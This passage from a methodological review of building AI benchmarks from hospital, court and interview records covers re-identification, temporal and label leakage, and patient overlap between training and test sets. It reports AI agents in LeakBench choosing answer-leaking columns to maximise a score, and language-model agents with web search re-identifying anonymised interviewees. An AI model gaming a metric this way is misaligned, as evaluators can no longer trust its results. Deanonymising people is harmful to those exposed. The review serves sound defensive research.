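The evidence for clinical notes is much weaker. The cardiology letters came from a collection that was already de-identified, so the team had to insert invented names before it could remove them. More than half of the people appeared in only one letter, so there was no second letter to link to it. Context linkage found the right person for only 2.7% of queries even before replacement, so a result near zero afterwards was almost inevitable. Maier and colleagues write in their discussion that these figures describe the collection more than the protection,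 which is a weaker claim than the blog post's "very safe".

The Erlangen and NYU results are compatible because the attackers start from different information. The Erlangen attackers look for names that the tool missed, or for a person whose name occurs in similar contexts elsewhere. The NYU attacker has a list of patients with their sex, insurance and home area, which the Erlangen attackers lack, and doesn't need any missed names. Adding detectors therefore helps against the Erlangen attacks but would do little against the NYU one.

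Using 13 detectors can also damage a benchmark, because a question may depend on a word that the system altered. The system altered about 13% of the ordinary words in the cardiology letters and 38% of those in the emails.

The court judgments raise a separate problem, because the originals are public. The team gave a language model ten candidate names for a person in a judgment, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. The model chose correctly 99.5% of the time from the original text, 11% when a false name replaced the real one, and 34% when "[PERSON]" replaced it. Probably, the model had read some of these cases during training and the false names misled it. But false names offer little protection, since anyone can change them back to "[PERSON]". On the cardiology letters, which are not freely available online, the model did no better than chance with either method.

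### What happened to 1,250 released interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI system had asked people how they use AI at work. The interviewees were 1,000 workers from many occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs, and Anthropic had redacted some details. The release let researchers test re-identification on people who were actually anonymous.

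Within weeks, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported on the scientists' interviews. Twenty-four of them mentioned published work, and a language model with web search found the specific publication for six of those. Some of these publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee outright. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Here the description of a research project is a quasi-identifier, and the public literature takes the place of the patient list.

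Lermen and colleagues then examined 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their system proposed a name for 11, and the researchers judged nine correct and two wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the matches, so the true number of correct matches is uncertain.

Two later studies covered all 1,250 interviews:

| Study | Interviews examined | Reported matches | What counted as a match |
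|---|---|---|---|
| Li, January 2026 | 24 scientists | 6 | a specific publication, checked by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues, February 2026 | 33 scientists | 9 | a named person, checked by hand |
| Li and colleagues, May 2026 | all 1,250 | 53 | a person or small group, with verifiable evidence |
| Wen and Li, autumn 2026 | all 1,250 | 43 | the same person in at least three of four runs |

The drop from 25% of a chosen group to about 4% of everyone is expected, since most workers have not published a description of their job. Such a search can also produce many false leads. The first pass in *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) yielded 124 confident results, but 60 pointed to Anthropic's dataset itself and three to a business or organisation. Repeating the search removes unstable guesses, so the 43 matches are well supported. They are not certain, though, because a model can make the same mistake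 four times. They may also undercount the people who could be found, because the researchers mainly used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini.

To get around the missing answers, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had publicly introduced themselves on Reddit. The best systems named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. They warn against applying this rate to the general population, because everyone in the set had a public profile to find. Professors were the easiest group to identify and actors the hardest, presumably because each film credits many actors, while a professor's research topic is often unique.

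Removing names helped only a little. On 143 of these interviews, chosen from those at least one system had solved, average accuracy fell from 75% to 62% when a standard tool masked names and similar details. At least one system still identified 85% of the people. A role, a project and a span of years can be enough to identify someone, and such tools do not look for that combination.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried a more targeted defence on the 53 real interviews they had found to be identifiable. Masking names and similar details left between 26 and 40 of the 53 people identifiable, depending on the attacking model. Their own method, which finds the details that make a person recognisable and rewrites only those passages, left between zero and seven. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the combinations of facts and opinions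 that a researcher might want to analyse, compared with 96% after simple masking. Losing about a quarter of that content may be acceptable in a study of attitudes to AI, but the builder of a medical benchmark would have to check every answer again.

These percentages don't transfer to hospital notes, because few patients have a public account of their admission that a search engine could find. The exceptions include patients whose crash was reported in the local news or who had a fundraising page for an operation. Bug reports and court files are more like the interviews, because many of the people in them have left public traces of the same events. For ordinary hospital patients, the more realistic threats are an insider with access to patient lists and an acquaintance who already knows part of the story. None of these experiments tested whether an acquaintance could recognise someone.

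### Kinds of harm

Being named is the most obvious harm, and its seriousness depends on what else is in the record. Ko and colleagues make this point about old internet search logs, from which an AI agent identified ten people. Once a name is attached, searches about illness, debt or a family crisis together form an account of that person's life. A benchmark that gives each patient the same code in every item carries a similar risk, because anyone who recognises a patient in one item can find all the others about them.

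Li notes that being identified could harm the interviewed scientists, because some had admitted doubts about their technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that their employers or journals might forbid. A wrong match can also harm someone else. In Wen and Li's experiment, systems sometimes found a page about the right person but chose someone else, and in 82% of those cases they named a specific individual unconnected to the interview.

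An attacker can also learn something private without matching records to people. Suppose a test includes 12 patients of the same age, sex and district, and all 12 have HIV. A neighbour who knows that a woman is among them can't tell which record is hers but still learns her diagnosis. A group of 12 satisfies the rule of 11, so a minimum group size makes it harder to identify someone's record but may do nothing to prevent this kind of inference. The inferences in the NYU experiment are much milder, since few people would mind a stranger guessing their borough.

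Patients can lose trust even if nobody attacks the data. Jiang and colleagues argue that good care depends on patients being honest with their doctors, and a patient who hears that hospitals share notes may not mention a drinking problem or an abortion. Their experiment doesn't measure this effect, so its size is unknown.

What people agreed to also affects whether they feel betrayed. When Li reported the six matches, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that its redactions were a courtesy. But the AI interviewer had told the general workers that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Someone who remembered that assurance better than the consent form would have had reason to speak freely.

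## Answers that leak in from after the moment of decision

By the time anyone turns the example hospital's files into a test, every patient in them has gone home or died. Each file therefore includes records from after the first 24 hours, such as later blood results, the discharge letter and the bill. A system given any of these records can look up the outcome instead of predicting it.

Leakage is information that reaches a tested system, raises its score, and would be missing in real use. In temporal leakage, the information comes from after the prediction time. This definition is hard to apply because hospital records often don't show when information became available.

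### The rule and its three clocks

Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, express the rule as a label of 1 or 0 for each input. If T is the prediction time and t(x) is the time when input x became available, then

A(x) = 1 if t(x) ≤ T, and 0 otherwise.

The system may use x only if A(x) is 1. Many inputs are calculated from others, and these take the lowest label among their sources:

A(derived) = min(A(source 1), A(source 2), …).

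At the example hospital, a patient's average heart rate over the first day gets a 1. A "severity score" that combines first-day blood pressure (1) with the number of operations during the whole stay (0) gets min(1, 0) = 0, so the builder has to drop it or recalculate it without the operations.

Deciding when an input "became available" is difficult because a record can have three different times. The event time is when something happened, the charted time is the time that staff attach to the entry, and the storage time is when the entry reached the record system. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at hour 23 but enters it at hour 26, with a charted time of hour 23. The event and charted times are both before a prediction made at hour 24, but a system reading the record at hour 24 would not have found the measurement.

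The gap can be much longer for laboratory results. If staff take blood at hour 20 to test for bacteria, the culture may need two days to grow. A database that dates the result by when staff took the blood makes it look as if the doctors knew about the infection on the first day.

The storage time is therefore the safest one to use, and Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend selecting data only by storage time in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. It has to be the storage time in the hospital's live system, since a research archive may have received its copy months later. A builder can still compare it with T when dates have been shifted, but not when they have been cut to the year.

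### Predicting death from the bill

Ramadan and colleagues studied a common source of temporal leakage, the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing. Hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge. In MIMIC-IV, trained professionals assign them after reading the signed notes.

The researchers trained three types of model to predict death in hospital from the codes alone, using 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV. On patients excluded from training, the best model, a logistic regression, had an AUROC of 0.976, and the other two scored 0.971 and 0.973. Published models trained on the same data with many additional inputs had done worse.

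Several of the most influential codes could not have been assigned by the time of prediction. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113, and an encounter for palliative care by 98. Brain death is legally death in the United States, so a model that uses this code to predict death already has the outcome as an input.

A stranger example was superficial injury to the cornea, the 17th most important code in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such a minor problem only when a patient is fairly stable. But an importance ranking doesn't show whether a code raises or lowers the predicted risk. Corneal injuries also occur in heavily sedated patients whose eyes don't close fully, so this code could instead be a sign of severe illness.

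The experiment doesn't measure how much of the 0.976 is due to leakage. Some codes describe conditions that staff knew about when the patient arrived, such as long-standing diabetes, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on those codes alone.

Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 of the most cited prediction studies based on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the current admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that same admission as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this. Using the codes probably affected some studies' scores much more than others. The team suspects that the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, but says it has no evidence for this.

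American hospitals also mark whether each coded condition was present on admission, but this flag does not reliably identify the codes that are safe to give a model. Coders add it after they have assigned the codes, and it records whether the patient had the condition on arrival, not whether anyone knew about it then. Suppose a patient arrives with stomach pain and a scan on the fourth day finds a tumour. The tumour was present on admission, so the flag is correct, but a model that receives the code at hour 24 has a diagnosis that the doctors had not yet made.

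Codes from earlier admissions are safer, as long as nobody changed them later in a dispute with an insurer. If the hospital keeps the time of each entry, another option is the problem list, where doctors note a patient's current conditions during care. MIMIC doesn't include problem lists.

Treatments and notes can leak in the same way. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, trained a model to predict which COVID-19 patients would need intensive care. The inputs included mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after a patient enters intensive care. Removing it lowered the model's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64.

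Notes written near the end of a stay often mention comfort care, family meetings or transfer arrangements. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a paper on AI in critical care, recommends checking that staff wrote each note before the prediction time. It also recommends repeating the analysis without the last 24 and 48 hours of each admission. The second step is a useful check, but it can't replace a fixed prediction time, because a hospital can't know which hours are the last until the stay has ended.

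### Reading the doctor's suspicion

Suppose that at hour 20 a doctor at the example hospital orders a troponin test, which looks for heart damage. The order is in the system before hour 24, so the rule allows it. A model can learn that patients with a troponin order are more likely to be having a heart attack, but the doctor who placed the order already suspected one.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call such orders clinician-initiated data, as opposed to test results and routine measurements. They give an example of how much the decision to test can reveal. On average, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count are more likely to be alive three years later than patients whose count was normal but came from a test at an unusual hour. The hour is informative because a doctor who orders blood tests in the middle of the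 night is probably worried about the patient.

To test how well such signals predict outcomes, they trained models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The models received patient and provider details known at admission and a list of the first day's charges, which recorded tests run and drugs given but not test results. They predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records, including notes and test results. The models trained on charges scored 0.82 for predicting stays of a week or more and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, compared with 0.86 and 0.77 for the full-record model.

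These comparisons are loose, because the published model came from two hospitals and used a full 24 hours of data, while the charges covered only the calendar day of admission. Similar scores also don't prove that the two models relied on the same information. But a builder can use the charges model as a baseline. If a model given every test result scores no higher than one given only the list of tests the doctors ordered, there is little reason to think those doctors would learn anything new from it.

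Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined this problem in a model that many American hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment improves survival. The model, made by the record-system company Epic, calculates a risk score for each patient every 20 minutes. The researchers evaluated it on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis, and varied the latest point in the stay at which a score could count. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis.

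| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first relevant order, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, which is temporal leakage. The 0.62 avoids this by excluding data from after the onset of sepsis. But in 85% of sepsis cases, staff had placed a relevant order before the patient met the criteria, and before that first order the model did no better than chance.

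Reliance on doctors' orders explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Less information is also available early in a stay, and the median number of orders on file for sepsis patients was 22 at the earlier cut-off compared with 79 at the later one. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that didn't use orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the simple one lost 0.09, so the 0.06 difference is a better, though rough, estimate of how much Epic's model depended on the orders.

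The scoring method may also have lowered the results. The researchers used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours and had no sepsis onset to end the scoring period. Patients without sepsis therefore had more time to reach a high score, which could help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

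Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. Both findings could be true, because an alert that comes after the first blood test might still make staff act faster, even if it doesn't identify anyone they had overlooked.

The official time of onset is also a poor guide to when a warning would be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians using descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that many models use as their label. A benchmark that tests predictions made one hour before that point may therefore be testing warnings that come six hours too late.

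### Why a ban on future data is not enough

Davis and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, argue that builders need more than the usual "no time machine rule". They propose considering the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions, and they accept that leakage is sometimes appropriate. For example, a hospital has good reason to use doctors' orders to predict how many intensive care beds it will need tomorrow, but those orders are a problem if the model is meant to find patients the doctors have missed.

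The formal rule can handle this difference if the builder chooses a prediction time that suits the purpose. For bed planning, hour 24 is fine. To test whether AI can recognise sepsis before staff do, the builder has to set the prediction time before the first order that suggests sepsis, so it will differ from patient to patient. Patients without sepsis then need comparable prediction times, or the timing could reveal the label.

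Leakage can also come from including the wrong patients. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues criticised a model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure in the following year with an AUROC of 0.870. Five of its six most important inputs were common blood pressure drugs. The prescriptions came before the prediction time, so a date check would not have flagged them. But many of the patients taking these drugs probably already had high blood pressure and lacked only the diagnosis in their records. The builder should remove those patients from the test, because deleting the drugs from the inputs would leave existing cases labelled as new.

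A label can also be calculated directly from the inputs. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026), an audit of autism screening models, examined datasets whose label was the result of a screening questionnaire and whose inputs included the answers to it. In the toddler data, the answers determined the label exactly, so a model could get a perfect score by learning how to add them up. The label leaked even though every answer was available on time. Because the label was only a screening result, even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could diagnose autism.

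### Court files written after the ruling

Court records pose a more basic problem, because the document that describes a case is often the judgment that decided it. In 2023, the legal researchers Medvedeva and McBride argued that few studies of "judgment prediction" actually predict future judgments. Most give the model the facts as stated in the judgment and ask it for the outcome.

Those facts are a product of the decision. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) explains that a legal fact is what the judge accepts as proven after hearing the evidence, and that judges usually settle the facts when they decide the case. If a worker says her manager threatened her and the manager denies it, the judgment may state simply that "the manager threatened the claimant". Before the hearing, nobody could have known that the judge would believe her. The paper proposes predicting from the evidence instead, because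 the parties usually collect it before the case starts or soon afterwards.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage in 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which handles disputes such as unfair dismissal. A language model had summarised the facts of each case, using a prompt designed to keep the result out of the summary. Other models then used the summary and a short description of each claim to predict whether the worker won, lost, or got some other outcome.

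The prompt didn't keep the outcome out of every summary. Doctoral students specialising in employment law read the summaries for 1,128 test claims, and at least one of two readers saw signs of the result in 289 of them (25.6%). The models scored higher on these claims than on the rest.

The team also looked for leaks in the 5,000 three-word phrases that its best simple model used. A language model marked 200 of them as revealing, including "respondents failed to". A model trained on only these 200 phrases predicted outcomes better than the law students did from the full summaries. When the team removed the 200 phrases and retrained the original model, its score hardly fell.

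Watson and colleagues conclude that models can still find useful signals after the leaks are removed. The evidence for this is weak because the list of leaks is unreliable. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each checked 30 of the phrases, and the professor agreed with the language model on 53% and the candidate on 67%. The retrained model may have used leaks that the list missed. Deleting phrases also can't restore facts that the judge left out because they didn't support the decision.

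The whole summary fails the rule for derived inputs because it is based on the judgment, which didn't exist at the prediction time, and masking parts of it can't change that. The proper remedy is to use documents filed before the hearing, but researchers can rarely get these in the UK. An earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights did use such documents, and the models' performance dropped. Watson and colleagues point out that early documents contain fewer leaks but may also lack information that properly affected the decision, and either or both may explain the drop.

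Software tests can have a similar flaw if the system can see later code that already includes the fix.

### Leaks that the builder adds

Some leaks appear only when someone prepares an institution's files for a test. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a dataset in which most of the positive cases come from one source and most of the negative ones from another. If the builder numbers the patients source by source, starting with the mostly positive source, a low number suggests a positive case. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues give a cancer example, in which patients from a specialist cancer hospital have similar record numbers.

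Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration*, found a more direct leak in their own benchmark. Each of its 494 items pairs database code with a written description, and an AI judge must decide whether the description contains an error. The original record identifiers contained the answers, with a marker for "clean" if the description was correct and the exact type of error if it was faulty.

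The time window can also reveal the label. Lasko and colleagues describe sepsis datasets that include sepsis patients' data from admission to the onset of sepsis, but everyone else's from admission to discharge. A model can then learn that a patient coming off a ventilator, as often happens near discharge, doesn't have sepsis. Removing data from after the onset was meant to prevent leakage, but doing this for only one group created a new leak. Using the same prediction time for everyone, such as hour 24, avoids this.

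### When an AI agent chooses the inputs

Researchers increasingly let AI agents build prediction models, and an agent trying to raise a score may pick inputs that leak the answer by itself. LeakBench tests for this by having an agent explore a table of hospital data with code, then choose which columns to use to predict death in hospital. The data consist of an artificial dataset, 430,731 admissions from MIMIC-IV, and records from several Chinese hospitals.

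The artificial dataset has three leaking columns: complications that arose during the stay, procedures, and length of stay. Bao and colleagues set the strength of these leaks to match their separate study of real hospital deaths. In that study, AUPRC was 0.242 with inputs known at admission and 0.444 with all the leaking inputs added.

Leakage is harder to notice in AUROC than in AUPRC. On MIMIC-IV, it raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. To see how this can happen, suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, close to MIMIC's rate, and a model without leakage ranks 800 survivors above all 200 deaths. Its AUROC is 1 − 800/9,800, or 0.92, and its AUPRC is about 0.11. If a leak reduces the number of survivors ranked above the deaths to 80, AUPRC rises by 0.39 to 0.50, but AUROC rises by only 0.07 to 0.99 because it was already close to its maximum of 1.

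In the main experiment, which used the artificial data, Bao and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. The first was to maximise AUROC, with no prediction time given. The second added that the prediction happens at admission and that the agent must not use later information.

| Model | Date (2026) | Runs with a leak, no time rule | Runs with a leak, explicit time rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
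| GPT-4o | August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Without a time rule, choosing a leaking column doesn't break any instruction, and Bao and colleagues attribute these results to a badly specified goal. A basic selection procedure with no language model also picked all three leaking columns in every run, whether its goal was AUROC or AUPRC. Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed that the leaking columns would raise the score but left them out. It had only three runs, in a different setup, so it can't be fairly compared with the other models.

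The task should state the prediction time. When it did, the two newer models tested in the main setup avoided the leaks in all 20 runs. With only ten runs per model, however, the study's 95% interval still includes a true leak rate of up to 31%. The September results are better documented than the August ones, for which the full logs are missing.

No independent experts have yet checked LeakBench's decisions about which inputs are available. In the Chinese records, for example, it accepts any diagnosis marked as present on admission, although Ramadan and colleagues' objection to such flags seems to apply there too.

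### Keeping leaks out

A builder should fix the prediction time before choosing any inputs. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (2026), a review of prediction studies in children, treats stating the starting point and the gap between prediction and outcome as a mark of quality. It also recommends checking that timestamps are in a possible order. If a result is recorded as stored before the laboratory received the sample, for instance, at least one of the two times is wrong. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that every paper briefly state where each type of input comes from and when it becomes available.

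After that, a program can delete everything with a storage time later than the prediction time. Calculated inputs need provenance lists, which record the original columns behind each one. LeakBench's checker uses these lists and rejects any calculated input without one. Provenance matters because names are easy to change. When Bao and colleagues gave the leaking columns harmless names, such as "severity_index" for length of stay, a filter based on forbidden names went from catching the leak in all ten runs to catching it in none. The provenance checker still caught it in all ten. However, the checker doesn't verify the lists, so a false list would defeat it.

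Grynets and colleagues used two tests to check that the answers in their benchmark stayed separate from the questions. For the first, they put a unique marker, called a canary, in every cell of the answer key, ran the whole process, and searched everything sent to or returned by the AI judge. Finding a marker there would have meant that part of the answer key was leaking.

The second was a label-permutation test, in which they rewrote all the labels and reran the process. If the labels play no part in building the questions, every character of each question must stay the same. At the example hospital, the builder could swap "died" and "discharged alive" in a copy of the outcome table and rebuild all the inputs. This would expose record numbers based on the outcome. It would also expose a time window that depends on the outcome, because changing the label would change how much of the file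 the system receives.

Neither test would detect a nurse's note about a patient's death, since the note is separate from the outcome table and stays the same when the labels change. The tests also can't rule out other giveaways. Grynets and colleagues replaced the revealing identifiers and confirmed that the labels were isolated, but a simple rule that flagged short descriptions as faulty still worked well, because many of the errors were omissions that made the faulty descriptions shorter. The rule scored 0.88 on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faulty and clean descriptions it judged correctly. The three AI judges scored between 0.81 and 0.89.

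Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues say that no statistical method can identify leakage on its own, and that researchers have to work out how each input relates to the outcome over time. A very high score, or a single input that accounts for most of it, is a good reason to look more closely. A clinician can then say whether staff would have had that information when they made the decision.

### Five fields at the example hospital

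Suppose a patient's file contains the five fields below, and the system must predict at hour 24 whether the patient will die before discharge.

| Field | Time it refers to | Time stored | Allowed at hour 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium result | hour 21 | hour 22 | yes |
| Admission note | hour 2 | last saved at hour 60 | no, unless an earlier version exists |
| Pneumonia code, marked present on admission | before hour 0 | after discharge | no |
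| Change in kidney function from admission to discharge | hours 1 and 130 | hours 2 and 131 | no |
| Request for a palliative care consultation | hour 20 | hour 20 | yes |

The admission note is the most serious loss, because it usually explains why the patient came in. If the archive has only the final text, the builder can't tell whether a sentence about a failing liver dates from hour 2 or hour 60. A hospital that saves every version can supply the one that existed at hour 24. For the kidney measurement, the builder can keep the admission value, which was in the system by hour 2, and drop the change.

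The palliative care request passes the rule, since a system in real use would see it too. But it also means the staff already consider the patient seriously ill, so a correct prediction of death may tell them nothing new. If the hospital wants a tool that finds patients whose danger the staff have not recognised, the builder should move the prediction time to before such requests, or report a separate score for patients who have none by hour 24.

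## The same patient, case or text on both sides of the split

The example hospital's 10,000 admissions belong to 6,000 patients. Suppose 4,000 of them had one admission and 2,000 had three. If the builder puts a random 80% of admissions into training, the chance that a returning patient's other two admissions are both in the test set with the first is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so there is a 96% chance that the model has trained on at least one of them. Returning patients account for about 1,200 of the 2,000 test admissions, and about 1,150 of those (58% of the whole test) share a patient with the training set.

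A model that recognises a patient can reuse what it learned about them in training. If the task is to identify diabetes, the label from a training admission is usually still right for the test admission. If the task is to predict death in hospital, a patient with a later admission in the training set must have survived the admission in the test set.

Group leakage occurs when training and test items share a patient, a case or an institution. It often appears alongside duplication, but they are different problems. An exact duplicate matches another record character for character, and a near-duplicate repeats most of another record's content. Records from one patient's admissions ten years apart may not share a sentence, while notes on two different patients may be almost identical because both came from the same form. A builder therefore has to check for shared patients and for repeated text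 separately.

### Where the repetition comes from

Repeat visits are common. *FairLens* (2020), which used an early version of MIMIC-IV, selected 43,697 patients with at least two admissions under an older set of diagnosis codes. They averaged 3.76 admissions each. Court data can have the same structure. The employment judgments that Watson and colleagues studied contained an average of 2.5 claims each, so a random split by claim would put parts of the same judgment on both sides.

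Staff also save drafts and edit them later, which leaves duplicate notes in MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the database. According to *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), these duplicates generally differ by only one or two words.

Most repeated text comes from templates and copying. A template is a standard passage that staff insert into many patients' notes, such as a list of normal findings. Copied-forward text comes from the same patient's earlier notes, as when a doctor copies yesterday's note and updates it for today. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that in a private collection averaging 24.5 notes per admission, 19.9% of sentences nearly repeated another sentence from the same admission, and 16.5% repeated one exactly.

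Other measurements are higher. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) tested a tool that strips out copied and templated text. It removed 47.3% of the characters in 435,797 notes, and about 80% of what it flagged was copied. The tool covers each patient's whole timeline and uses the record system's data on where text came from, so it should find more than a comparison within one admission. The copied share also varies with who wrote the note. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, which covers 60,127 notes, text by residents (doctors in training) was 50% copied, 34% templated and 16% newly entered, while text by senior doctors was 17% copied. The residents' copied share was 42% in 2017 and later reached 56%.

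Builders create more duplicates when they turn one record into several items. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) gives an example in which six items about a 77-year-old man contain the same passage, word for word, about his transfer to intensive care. A random split of those items would almost certainly put the passage on both sides.

### Two databases from one hospital

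Datasets that look separate can also overlap. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012, and its admissions from 2008 to 2012 are also in MIMIC-IV. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022), in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*, explain that MIMIC-IV uses a different method of date shifting and new patient numbers, so researchers cannot link a person's records across the two releases. Anyone who trains a model on one release and tests it on the other will be testing it partly on patients in its training data.

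Park, Sayom and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, searched for the shared admissions with no common patient number to match on. They described each admission by the patient's age and sex, the type of admission, and summary statistics for 50 laboratory measurements. They compared 58,110 admissions in MIMIC-III with 443,852 in MIMIC-IV and found 1,231 exact matches, or 7,886 matches under a looser rule. As a check, they repeated the search on the CareVue subset, a version of MIMIC-III from which Johnson and colleagues had removed everyone with a hospitalization in MIMIC-IV. The counts fell to 0 and 54.

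The true overlap is probably much larger than 7,886. If MIMIC-III's admissions are spread roughly evenly over its years, about 20,000 of them fall in the shared period, so even the looser rule missed most of those.

### From CheXNet to a challenge dataset

A well-known early case of group leakage involved CheXNet, a model that Stanford researchers presented in 2017 as matching or exceeding radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. At first they split it by image, which put X-rays of the same patients on both sides of the split. A corrected version of the paper split the data by patient and still reported that the model performed better than the average radiologist. The code repository *chest xray 14* also offered a split by image, with a warning that official splits by patient had only recently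 become available.

The problem came up again in a later radiology challenge. In *Split by patient and not study?*, dataset user sthyland told the organisers that many patients in the data from PadChest, a collection of X-rays and reports, were in both the training and validation sets. The organisers replied that they had not split by patient, but that the test set contained no PadChest data. The overlap could therefore mislead teams choosing between versions of a model, but it would not directly inflate their final scores.

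### The pathology audit

The most detailed recent check, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, July 2026), examined tests in which a model answers questions about scanned slides of tumour tissue. Most of these tests, and most of the models' training data, come from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive with samples from many hospitals.

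Each TCGA slide has an identifier with three nested parts: the source hospital, the patient and the slide. A patient can have several slides, and a hospital has many patients. A test slide is patient-leaked if the training data include any slide from the same patient. It is institution-leaked if its patient is new but its hospital is not, and clean if both are new. For a whole benchmark, the researchers calculated two ratios:

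patient overlap = (test patients who are also in training) ÷ (all test patients)

hospital overlap = (test hospitals that are also in training) ÷ (all test hospitals)

Suppose a test set has 50 patients from five hospitals, and the training data include other patients from all five. Patient overlap is then 0%, but hospital overlap is 100%. Zhang and colleagues found the same percentages in a real pair of training and test sets.

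| Training data | Test | Patient overlap | Hospital overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-Bench, training part | WSI-VQA, test part | 100% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | WSI-VQA, test part | 66.3% | 94.7% |
| WSI-VQA, training part | WSI-VQA, test part | 0% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | SlideBench-VQA | 0% | 85.5% |
| SlideInstruction+ | SlideBench-VQA | 0% | 11.0% |

WSI-VQA separated patients correctly, but every hospital in its test set was also in its training set. This matters because a slide can carry traces of the laboratory that prepared it.

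The paper's headline range for patient overlap, 92.3% to 100%, compares the training set of WSI-Bench with two popular tests. Some other pairs overlapped slightly less. WSI-Bench's own training and test sets shared 83.1% of their patients, so anyone using that benchmark as supplied has the same problem. These figures are minimums, because the check relies on TCGA identifiers and can't detect relabelled slides.

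The researchers ran one published model, WSI-LLaVA, on SlideBench-VQA and compared its accuracy on patients in its training data with its accuracy on other patients.

| Items | Accuracy, patients in training | Accuracy, new patients | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy questions | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 |
| Endometrial cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 |
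| Diagnosis questions | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 |

This is weak evidence that the overlap raised scores. In the microscopy row, 64.3% is nine correct answers out of 14, and one more would have almost closed the gap. Even with 58 items, chance alone could easily move the result by ten points. Zhang and colleagues accept that the size of the gap is imprecise and rely on its being positive in four subsets they treat as independent, but the third row includes all of the second. Removing the second row's items from the third leaves the colon cancer items, where accuracy was about 64% for both groups.

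Their comparison across models doesn't settle the matter either. They note that the highest published scores occur on heavily overlapping tests, but PathGen-LLaVA had a 94.3% patient overlap with SlideBench-VQA and scored only 46.5%, while SlideChat had none and scored 81.2%. The overlap is well documented, and a simple classifier using the output of one common slide encoder could pick out the right patient 20.3% of the time, 65 times the chance rate. Models therefore plausibly benefit from the overlap, though how much WSI-LLaVA gained is unknown.

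Other studies report larger effects. Zhang and colleagues cite a pathology study in which accuracy rose by up to 41 points when tiles from the same patient's slides were on both sides of the split. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hammad and Rababah, who showed that cutting up and multiplying social media posts before the split can put pieces of one post on both sides. Their F1 score fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 when they kept everything from each original post on the same side and multiplied only the training posts.

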